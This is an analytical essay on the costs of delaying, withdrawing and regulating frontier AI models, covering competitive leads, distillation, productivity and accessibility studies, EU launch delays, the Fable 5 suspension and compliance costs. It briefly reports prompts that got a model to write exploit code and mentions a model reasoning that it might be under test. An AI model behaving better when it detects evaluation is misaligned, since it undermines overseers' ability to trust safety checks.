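For a leading company, losing its position matters more than losing revenue. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that Amodei considers six weeks significant because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Holding Mythos back for four months could therefore erase an entire lead. Progress has also sped up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). At twice the speed, a six-week pause in development gives up as much progress as a three-month pause would have a year earlier.

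A model can also lose value during a delay. According to TechCentral.ie, the investment research company Morningstar found that the price of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. At that average rate, the price halves about every four months. A model held back for four months might therefore sell for half as much if rivals had matched it by then, but could keep its price if they had not.

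Customers pay extra for the best model. On Vercel, a platform where software developers can choose among many AI models, openly downloadable models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. Its lead is therefore worth more than its share of usage suggests, which is also why a leading company is reluctant to wait while others carry on.

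It is harder to estimate how much of its lead Anthropic loses by postponing pretraining, because its researchers keep working, though on a smaller scale. In Lifland's model, the delay to dangerous capabilities was only two or three days, which suggests that the loss is small. If so, the pause also gives the rest of the world little extra time. A company therefore can't easily claim both that a pause sacrificed much of its lead and that it hardly slowed its research. The security work is an exception, because better protection of the weights is useful even if the next model isn't delayed.

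Amodei gives a different reason for protecting the lead. He thinks a company that practises safety influences its competitors more when it is ahead, partly because job candidates tell the companies they turn down why they chose Anthropic. By his account, a costly precaution can recover some of its cost by attracting talented staff. Mowshowitz replies that a company in second place can also influence its rivals, and Amodei concedes this. Neither has measured the effect, and recruits may also come for the salary or the prospects.

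### What Chinese developers gain from American releases

American companies often say that China will catch up if they slow down, but Chinese developers also gain from American releases in several ways. The most direct is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. A developer can also use the stronger model to write research code or to grade its own model's attempts. Once a product is on sale, other developers also know that what it does is possible.

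Developers also earn money from customers who distill their models. Asianet Newsable notes that Anthropic is trying to limit distillation but did not disclose how much revenue it generates. Anthropic has also turned away firms under Chinese control, another of the nine costly decisions on Amodei's list. If a delay postpones some sales to people copying the model, a developer that cares about its lead should count that postponement as a gain.

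Published estimates put Chinese developers about seven months behind the American frontier. Based on computing power alone, they would be about 13 months behind, but copying closes about half of that gap. TechCentral.ie cites an Epoch AI finding that openly downloadable models, including China's Kimi, trail closed ones by about four months on average. The two figures may measure different things, because the gap to a model on sale is shorter than the gap to one that an American company still keeps for its own staff.

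These numbers can be used to test the claim that holding back releases also slows the followers. If a Chinese developer's own computing power would leave it 13 months behind, and copying closes half the distance between that position and the best American model on sale, it ends up 6.5 months behind without any delay, close to the published estimate. If all the leading American companies then hold their models back for four months but keep developing at full speed, the best model available for copying is four months older, and the Chinese developer loses half of that, two months.

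| American policy | Chinese lag behind the best internal model | Chinese lag behind the best model on sale |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Releases four months late, development unchanged | 8.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Development itself four months behind schedule | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |

Late releases slow followers, but only by about half the length of the delay. The American lead in internal models grows by two months, while the lead in models that customers can buy shrinks by two months. Slowing development shortens both leads by two months. A government worried about military uses might care mostly about internal models and so prefer late releases to slower development. A company selling to customers abroad would find late releases no better than slower development, since its rivals there would be two months closer behind either way.

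The calculation assumes that American developers wait together. If Anthropic waited alone for four months while a rival two months behind it kept selling, Chinese developers could copy the rival's models. The best model on sale would be only two months older than it would have been without the delay, so the Chinese developers would lose one month instead of two. They would lose even less if the rival were closer to Anthropic.

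The assumption that copying closes half of the gap is also crude. Copying may pass on particular skills better than general ability, and a Chinese developer with more computers of its own would depend on it less. If copying closed only a quarter of the gap, a four-month delay would set followers back one month. Theft of the weights would make the delay pointless, because the thief would get the unreleased model itself.

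There is too little recent evidence to settle the question. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. This was about eight months after Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models and four months after they went on general sale in June. The delay held Chinese developers up if they copied what they needed after June, but not if they got there mostly by themselves. The comparison covers only hacking. Anthropic also campaigns for tighter controls on exports to China, so it has some interest in describing Chinese models as close behind. Either way, the months before June gave defenders time to repair some of their software.

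Amodei accepts that slowing down would reduce the United States' advantage, but thinks the advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He would also protect it, chiefly by limiting China's access to advanced chips. In the example above, widening the gap in computing power from 13 months to 17 would restore a 6.5-month lead after a four-month slowdown in development. It is doubtful that export controls could widen the gap that much, and they would help only if they did so before the slowdown ended.

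## What a delay costs users: productivity and accessibility

When a developer postpones a model, users keep the models they already have, so they lose only the new model's advantages over the current one during the delay. Withdrawing a model harms users more, because those who have built their work around it have to change that work back. A ban on a whole service can leave users with nothing comparable.

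Most productivity studies compare people who use AI with people who don't. These studies measure how much productivity users would lose under a ban, and give only indirect evidence of how much they would lose from a delay.

### How much newer coding tools add

The best recent evidence comes from software development, where researchers can count what people produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues check before accepting. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early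 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

Some of that rise had causes other than AI. He and colleagues compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of coworkers in the same month, and attributed a 46% rise to AI. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so most firms would probably gain less.

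Anthropic released three new models during the study, and the researchers looked for a jump in output after each. They also looked for one in August 2025, when no new model came out, and found an effect as large as those after the releases, so they concluded that they could not separate the effect of better models from the general rise in use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising for months as the developer used it more. If practice caused this growth, a firm waiting for the next model would keep improving with the old one.

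Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing website GitHub, and matched people who adopted an AI tool with similarly active people a year earlier. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

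Among people who took up Anthropic's Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the company's best models, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 was released. Early users of a tool whose underlying model did not change showed no such growth, so Demirer and colleagues credit better models more than practice. But their data end on 22 December 2025, only a few weeks after Opus 4.5 came out, and the rise might partly be a burst of commits like the one they found in developers' first weeks with a new tool. Newer models probably help, but neither study shows by how much.

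Much of the extra code also never reaches users. The tools that raised commits by 180% raised the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by only 30%, because people still have to review the code and decide what to publish. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on four app marketplaces but no increase in total use.

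Using agents that work alongside the developer was associated with 109% more commits and 20% more releases, so releases rose about a fifth as much as commits. If a new model kept that proportion, a 10% gain in coding output would produce about 2% more finished software. The gain may be larger for firms that write software for their own use, which the study did not cover.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June, suggests a similar gap across whole firms. Among respondents who use AI at work, 80% said it had improved their own productivity, but only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Several stronger models had come out in the meantime, so model quality probably wasn't what held profits back at most firms. But the question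 was only whether AI had any effect, so the answers would not show larger gains at firms that already profited from it. About 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with AI, a saving that a count of public releases would miss.

### The value of a better model to one firm

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured how much newer models help workers by having more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers complete professional tasks with one of 13 models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by 8%, though the gains were smaller when the model had to use tools as an agent. An earlier experiment under the same title (Merali, 2024) found that translators worked 12.3% faster with a model trained with ten times as much computing power, and that the gain was four times larger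 for less skilled translators. Both experiments predate the models of 2026, which may be improving faster.

These results give a rough estimate of *g*, the daily value of a new model over the current one in the break-even rule for staged release. If task times fall 8% with each year of model progress, a model that is six months newer shortens tasks by about 4%. Staff who use AI for a quarter of their work would then save about 1% of their total working time. A firm with 100 staff paid $80,000 each spends $8 million a year on pay, so the saving is worth about $80,000 a year, or about $219 a day.

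The earlier example of a two-week stage had a break-even ratio of 28. At that ratio, staging is worthwhile for this firm only if a fault would cost it more than about $6,100 a day. The example allows ten days for somebody to notice the fault, so the total cost would have to exceed about $61,000, roughly two working days' pay for the entire staff.

| How much newer the model is | Share of work done with AI | Working time saved | *g* per day | Daily cost of a fault at which staging pays |
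|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | A quarter | 0.35 points | $77 | $2,100 |
| Six months | A quarter | 1 point | $219 | $6,100 |
| One year | A quarter | 2 points | $438 | $12,300 |
| Six months | All of it | 4 points | $877 | $24,500 |

The first row is probably closest to an ordinary release, since the leading developers now release new models every few months. The value of *g* could be higher, because an employee costs a firm more than the salary and the work may be worth more than it costs. It could also be lower, because saved time may not turn into anything useful. If only a fifth of it did, as with the software releases, $219 would fall to about $44.

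Newer models can also cost more to run. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times. At the April 2026 rate, Claude Code for a hundred developers would cost about $2,800 a day. If a new model raised that by 8%, the extra cost would cancel a one-point saving at the salaries in the example.

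If the old model stays on sale, a cautious firm can keep using it for a fortnight while others find the new one's faults, so it doesn't need the developer to delay the release for everyone. A general delay also holds back the firms that would gain most from adopting the new model early. It adds protection mainly where customers would judge the risk badly or where people other than the customer would be harmed.

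### What disabled people gain from newer models, and what they risk

For some people, a new model makes something possible for the first time, which the average gain doesn't show. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications for Blind and Low Vision People* (Gonzalez Penuela, Collins and colleagues, 2024), 16 participants photographed their surroundings for two weeks and rated an app's descriptions. Their average satisfaction was 2.76 out of 5. Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with an app built on a newer kind of model that handles both images and text. Satisfaction averaged 4.15 among the first six people whose diaries they analysed. The groups were small and the apps differed in other ways, but the improvement looks far larger than a saving of a few per cent of working time.

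A staged release can give disabled people access first. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, got GPT-4's ability to interpret images in March 2023, about six months before OpenAI offered it to ChatGPT subscribers. According to OpenAI's system card for the feature, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it until August, and 16,000 users were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day by September. The delay protected the general public and harmed these users much less than it would have if OpenAI had chosen its first group by commercial value.

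Blind users wanted descriptions of the people they met, which sighted people get at a glance, but OpenAI restricted descriptions of faces because of the risks to privacy and fairness. This loss falls almost entirely on people who can't see the faces for themselves, and it would count as zero in an estimate based on wages.

People who speak languages that AI models handle poorly also tend to gain more from a new model than English speakers do. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI translated a test of general knowledge into 26 languages. In 24 of them, including Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 had in English. GPT-4 still did much worse in Telugu (62.0%) than in English (85.5%), and translated exam questions are an imperfect guide to everyday use. Newer models can also be cheaper to use in these languages, because developers usually charge by the token, a short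 piece of text, and newer models can need fewer tokens for the same sentence. In OpenAI's own example, a Gujarati sentence took 33 tokens with GPT-4o, down from 145.

Faults can also do these users more harm. Someone who can't hear a recording or see a photograph has more trouble spotting an error. The blind participants in the 2025 study trusted the app even for advice on doses of medicine, and Be My Eyes warned its users not to rely on AI for prescriptions or for crossing the street. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues found that OpenAI's speech-recognition model invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcripts. It did so more often for people who pause a lot, including many people with aphasia, a language impairment often caused by a stroke.

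The European Disability Forum, which represents disabled people's groups across Europe, campaigned for the EU's AI Act to require accessibility in all AI systems, but the final law requires it only of high-risk ones. Meeting such a requirement takes time before release, but a product that doesn't work with screen readers, the software that reads a display aloud, excludes blind users however early it comes out.

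### AI features that reached Europe late

Several companies have launched AI products in the EU months after launching them elsewhere, which provides a partial test of what users lose when features arrive late.

| Feature | First launch | EU launch | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023, US and UK | July 2023 | Questions from Ireland's data-protection regulator |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023, US | March 2025 | The Irish regulator's objection to training on users' posts |
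| Questions about what the wearer sees, on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses | April 2024, US and Canada | Spring 2025 | Meta's complaint that European rules were unpredictable |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | EU competition law, according to Apple |
| Live translation through Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | EU competition law, according to Apple |

A regulator intervened before the European launches of Bard and Meta's assistant, so regulation caused at least part of those delays. The cause of Apple's delays is less certain. The Digital Markets Act makes the largest technology platforms open some of their functions to competitors. Apple said that doing so could weaken its users' privacy and security, but no authority had told it to delay anything. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's decision to delay as an admission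 that its AI would shut out competitors. Apple also wants the law repealed, which gives it a reason to let European customers notice the delays.

Comparing the iPhone with the Mac helps separate the two explanations. The Act's strictest rules cover the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, and European Mac owners could use Apple Intelligence from October 2024 if they set their computers to American English. This supports Apple's claim that the law caused the delay on iPhones. But Apple did not add French, German, Italian or Spanish until spring 2025, so many Europeans would have waited until then for a version in their own language regardless of the law. Samsung had been selling phones that translate live calls in Europe since early 2024. European customers who cared enough about translation could buy one of those, so they lost less than the full value of the missing feature.

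The delay to Meta's glasses was probably worse for some blind people, since the glasses describe what is in front of the wearer and leave both hands free. A blind person in Madrid waited about a year longer than one in Toronto, though a phone app could do part of the job. Neither privacy law nor competition law involves testing a model for dangerous abilities, so these cases are evidence of how delays harm users but can't show how valuable independent evaluation is.

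Italy went further in the spring of 2023, when its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared the daily output of more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Without ChatGPT, less experienced developers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. A similar ban would hurt much more now, since about 90% of pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied were labeled as AI-written by April 2026.

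### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American government caused a similar withdrawal in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted security partners. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about this. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

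The two sides disagree about whether the flaw justified the suspension. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the technique narrow and said the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or remove the model, and he had refused. Anthropic had an interest in playing the flaw down, and outsiders have seen too little of the evidence to settle the disagreement.

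The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, so customers went without it for about 18 days. Most lost little, since Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) describes the immediate impact as limited because the model had been on sale for only three days. If Fable 5 saved one percentage point more working time than Opus 4.8, the 100-person firm in the example would have lost about $3,900 over the 18 days, and only if it had switched to Fable 5 at once.

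The disruption was worse for companies that had set their software to adopt the newest model automatically. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised firms to check their internal tools and customer systems for such connections. Gartner warned that some work might have to go back to people because no weaker model could do it. Far more firms would have been in that position if the suspension had come after six months of sales. Officials do customers much less harm if they object to a model before its release, which is an argument for giving evaluators enough time to test it first.

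Gartner called the order the first time a government had blocked access to a live model, but Italy had already done so with ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) speculated that OpenAI might hesitate before its next release and that foreign customers might move to models from their own countries. OpenAI has since released several models. Foreign customers may have become warier of American suppliers, but a prediction made four days after the order is not evidence of this.

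Fable 5 was also slightly less useful when it came back. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, and Opus 4.8 handled the flagged requests. Subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after 7 July they would have to pay extra to use it. Anthropic extended the deadline to 12 July after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026).

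Anthropic permanently included Fable 5 in its more expensive plans from 20 July. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the original restriction to a shortage of computing capacity and the change to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol. Subscribers on cheaper plans still have to pay extra, so Anthropic's pricing has limited their access for longer than the government did.

### The comparison with slow drug approval

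Economists have studied the cost of waiting for approval most thoroughly in medicine. In 1962, Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The law followed the discovery that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Most were outside the United States, where a government reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the drug off the market by asking for more evidence. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated that the law cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained by avoiding ineffective ones.

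From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hire more reviewers and decide sooner. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* that earlier access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that were later withdrawn led to the loss of at most 56,000. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards than drugs approved at other times. Together these results suggest paying for more reviewers without rushing them. This also makes sense for AI, where a few organisations do most of the independent testing.

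The estimates for drugs don't carry over to AI. A patient with an untreatable disease may die while waiting for a drug, whereas a firm waiting for a model keeps using the old one, so delay does less harm in AI than in medicine. Delay is more expensive for AI in another respect, because a drug can sell for decades but a model may lead its rivals for only a few months. A six-month review would take up a small part of a drug's useful life but might outlast a model's lead.

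The risks also fall on different people. A harmful drug mostly injures those who take it, and a doctor can help them weigh the danger against their illness. When an AI agent breaks into a company's network, the victim never accepted the risk and had no share in the benefit. This strengthens the case for checking AI before release, but the checks are less reliable than drug trials because a model may behave better when it detects a test. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in one. Making customers wait may also leave much of the danger in place, because an AI developer, unlike a drug company, can use an unreleased product to build the next one.

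Drug regulators tend to wait too long because the public blames them for approving a harmful drug but rarely notices the deaths caused by approving a good one late. An AI developer that decides for itself is more likely to release too early, because others bear much of the harm. Giving a government the power to block releases would replace the developer's bias with the regulator's, so someone would need to measure what users lose while they wait.

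## Broad rules and the advantage of large firms

Customers also depend on developers competing to serve them. A rule that drove out small developers could cost customers more over the years than any single late model. The argument that broad rules do this has four steps:

1. Complying with a rule costs roughly the same whatever the size of the firm.
2. The cost therefore takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue.
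3. Some small firms leave the market because of it, and others never enter.
4. The established firms face less competition.

Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a firm that earns $50 billion, 2% for one that earns $500 million and 10% for one that earns $100 million. If each firm's profit before this cost is 10% of revenue, compliance takes 0.2% of the largest firm's profit, 20% of the middle firm's and all of the smallest firm's.

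The arithmetic is correct, but whether small firms then leave the market or stay out of it depends on their other costs. Established firms also gain little if those small firms would never have competed with them.

### What happened after Europe's data-protection law

The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It limits what companies may do with the personal data of people in the EU, wherever those companies are based, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

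Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites use for services such as advertising, hosting and counting visitors. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 popular sites as if from France and recorded each site's vendors. One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. Sites mostly kept the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Products owned by Google and Facebook accounted for the increase.

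Three quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline, too fast for vendors to have gone out of business, so fixed costs can't be the main reason. Websites stopped using them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that customers may prefer a large vendor because its product is better or it seems legally safer.

The effect was mostly temporary. By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, which was still 6.3% more concentrated. But vendor use had been growing for a decade, so a return to the old level might hide some lasting loss. Regulators also fined no companies in this industry until the end of 2020, and stricter enforcement might have had a more lasting effect.

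*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reported a much larger effect, based on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps left when the law took effect, and the rate of new app launches fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so the law seems to have kept out some good apps as well as many that nobody wanted. The paper's economic model estimates the long-run loss to consumers at 32% of the value they got from apps.

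A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google had removed many of these apps itself. Google was purging outdated and low-quality apps for the first time in the store's ten years, and more than 116,000 disappeared in a single day about two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store shrank only from 2.03 million apps to 1.96 million over the summer of 2018, in line with an earlier trend. Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policies as an explanation and thought the timing didn't fit, but according to the reply, they missed the purge.

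The objection doesn't affect their survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had developed an app but decided not to launch it. Developers who disliked the law may have blamed it for decisions they would have made anyway, but the survey also missed developers who had already given up. The law probably led developers to remove some apps and discouraged them from launching others, but a third of the store is too high an estimate.

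It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI. The GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, including a student with one app, whereas most rules for frontier AI apply only to a few very large developers. An app costs little to make, so a few thousand euros of legal advice can be enough to deter its developer. Training a frontier model costs so much that compliance adds little to the total. The app study is a better guide to rules for the many small firms that build products on other companies' models.

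The finding about websites may carry over better, because it concerns what customers do. If large laboratories must pass an annual audit and small ones are exempt, a hospital choosing a supplier may prefer an audited one. The small laboratories would then save the cost of the audit but lose customers.

### What the EU's AI Act costs

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a place at a school, and separate duties for general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude.

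The best-known cost estimate is from Mueller (2021), *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank. He estimated that the act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. A small firm with one high-risk product could pay up to €400,000.

Mueller took his figures from a study that the think tank CEPS helped write for the European Commission. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected that he had misused them. He seemed to have applied a 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI, but CEPS had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. With that share, the same calculation gives about €3 billion. Even this is too high, because the 17% applies only to a firm that did none of the required work before the law.

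The dispute about small firms is harder to settle. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for checking a product, costs between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller probably added the €330,000 and one year's maintenance to reach his €400,000. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff called it misleading to count this cost at all, since most companies making AI systems already have such procedures. A medical-device maker may have them, but a ten-person start-up is much less likely to. For a start-up with €2 million in annual revenue, even the lower set-up cost is nearly a tenth of that revenue.

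DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the companies that would pay, has put the cost of the Act at €3.3 billion a year, according to *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a Parliament Magazine article arguing for postponement. That is about five times the corrected figure.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of compliance for general-purpose models. It assumed that five extra staff would spend at least three months evaluating each model, that outsiders would also evaluate it, and that the developer would write documentation and set up quality management. The last column gives the total for these items.

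| Computing operations used in training | Investment to build the model | Compliance as a share | Compliance in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | 1.34% | About €0.8 million |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | 0.42% | About €1.0 million |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | 0.22% | About €1.0 million |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | 0.07% | About €1.4 million |

These figures strongly support the entrenchment argument's claim about fixed costs, since investment grows 33-fold while the cost of compliance less than doubles. But the effect appears tiny, because a developer that can raise €61 million is unlikely to abandon a model over €800,000. The estimate uses a draft that was stricter than the proposals then under negotiation, but it priced an outside evaluation at only about €100,000 to €400,000, and evaluations have grown since then. The Future Society wanted tougher rules, so it had a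 reason to make them look cheap. Still, a developer that released five of the largest models a year would pay about €7 million at these prices, so the example of $10 million a year is plausible.

### Which firms the frontier laws cover

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, and all three use the same two thresholds. A firm becomes a frontier developer when it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It becomes a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that New York counts a model only if its computing cost exceeded $100 million.

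| Law | Who is covered | Who has the heavier duties | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Those with revenue above $500 million | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, with computing costs above $100 million | Those with revenue above $500 million | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Those with revenue above $500 million | Every year from 2028 |
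| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The law requires evaluation, but not an annual audit |

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law also calls for a public computing cluster. If California builds the cluster and small firms can use it, the law could reduce the computing costs of entering the market while adding compliance costs.

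Illinois added annual audits by an independent third party. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains that auditors must have no financial conflicts of interest, and that developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, or 24 if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury. Civil penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whatever the firm's revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a firm just above the threshold and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion, and either might find it cheaper than a $10 million compliance programme. A fine set as a share of revenue, as in the GDPR, would be fairer to smaller firms and harder for the largest to ignore.

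Businesses that merely use AI, such as a company that builds a booking system on Claude, have no duties under these state laws. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois law "deliberately narrow". According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the computing total includes later modifications of a model as well as the original training run, so a large developer cannot avoid the law by training in stages.

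The EU law covers more firms. Its threshold for the heaviest duties on general-purpose models is ten times lower than the American one, and it has no revenue threshold, so a well-funded European start-up could face them before it earns anything. Developers who publish their weights under a free licence can skip some of the paperwork unless their model is above the threshold. Businesses that only use a general-purpose model don't take on its developer's duties, but if they build a high-risk product with it, they must meet the high-risk rules, including the quality management system. Small firms' compliance costs therefore come mostly from the rules on uses, which the EU has put off until December 2027 at the earliest.

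Dean Ball, who later worked in the White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan made a similar criticism of rules on how AI is used in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argued that such rules deter customers from adopting AI, which also burdens developers. They also think that rules triggered by a model's computing total soon go out of date. They would regulate the largest developers as companies, as American law regulates banks and insurers.

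### The charge that the laboratories wrote rules for themselves

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has long accused Anthropic of wanting rules that protect it from competitors. In October 2025 he called its lobbying a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the officials or rules meant to restrain it. In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposed body that would test models before release, supposedly modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the state vehicle offices known for their queues. He predicted that "all these models are gonna get lined up in a queue" and said that China would win.

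Waiting also adds a fixed cost, which strengthens Sacks's point. A start-up with a year's cash and nothing to sell would spend a quarter of that cash during a three-month wait, while Anthropic would keep selling its existing models. But this harms a start-up only if the law requires it to wait.

Townhall's opinion article *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major carrier in 40 years. The board decided whether the country needed another airline, while a safety tester would decide only whether a model was dangerous, but a tester that took years to decide could keep new firms out just as effectively. The article also compares audits with liability as ways to control harm, arguing that "Audits are fixed costs a large company absorbs easily and a startup cannot", while liability grows with the damage a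 product does.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that onerous regulations "will strangle new companies in the cradle". Freedom Bunker (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objects even to rules that exempt small firms and cover only the frontier laboratories, because he thinks companies with plenty of lawyers will write those rules and then shut everyone else out. His worry is more plausible where regulators rely on the industry for expertise, as they do in AI.

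The state laws address the complaint about start-ups fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, and both will have to pay for its audits. A laboratory that wanted to burden its small rivals would have asked for a lower threshold. But the cost to the laboratories is limited evidence of good faith, because a $10 million programme would take only about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A large laboratory can support such a law for the good publicity alone.

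Companies may also support a mild rule to avoid a harsher one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined one frontier developer's published blueprint for regulation. It found that the developer had specified federal pre-emption, which stops states from making their own rules, in far more detail than the methods for measuring risk. The blueprint addressed liability for severe harm with a single principle. Pre-emption may simply have been easier to specify, but it was also the part most useful to the industry.

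Sacks makes a different accusation when he tells the laboratories "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". The accusation concerns agreements to slow down together, which could protect each participant's position even if every start-up were exempt. It is a much weaker objection to audits, which don't require rivals to agree on anything.

### Firms near the threshold

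A revenue threshold protects small firms but could discourage them from growing past it. If crossing $500 million in revenue adds $10 million a year in costs, and a firm keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $50 million of revenue to cover those costs. A firm with revenue between $500 million and $550 million would therefore be better off staying just below the threshold.

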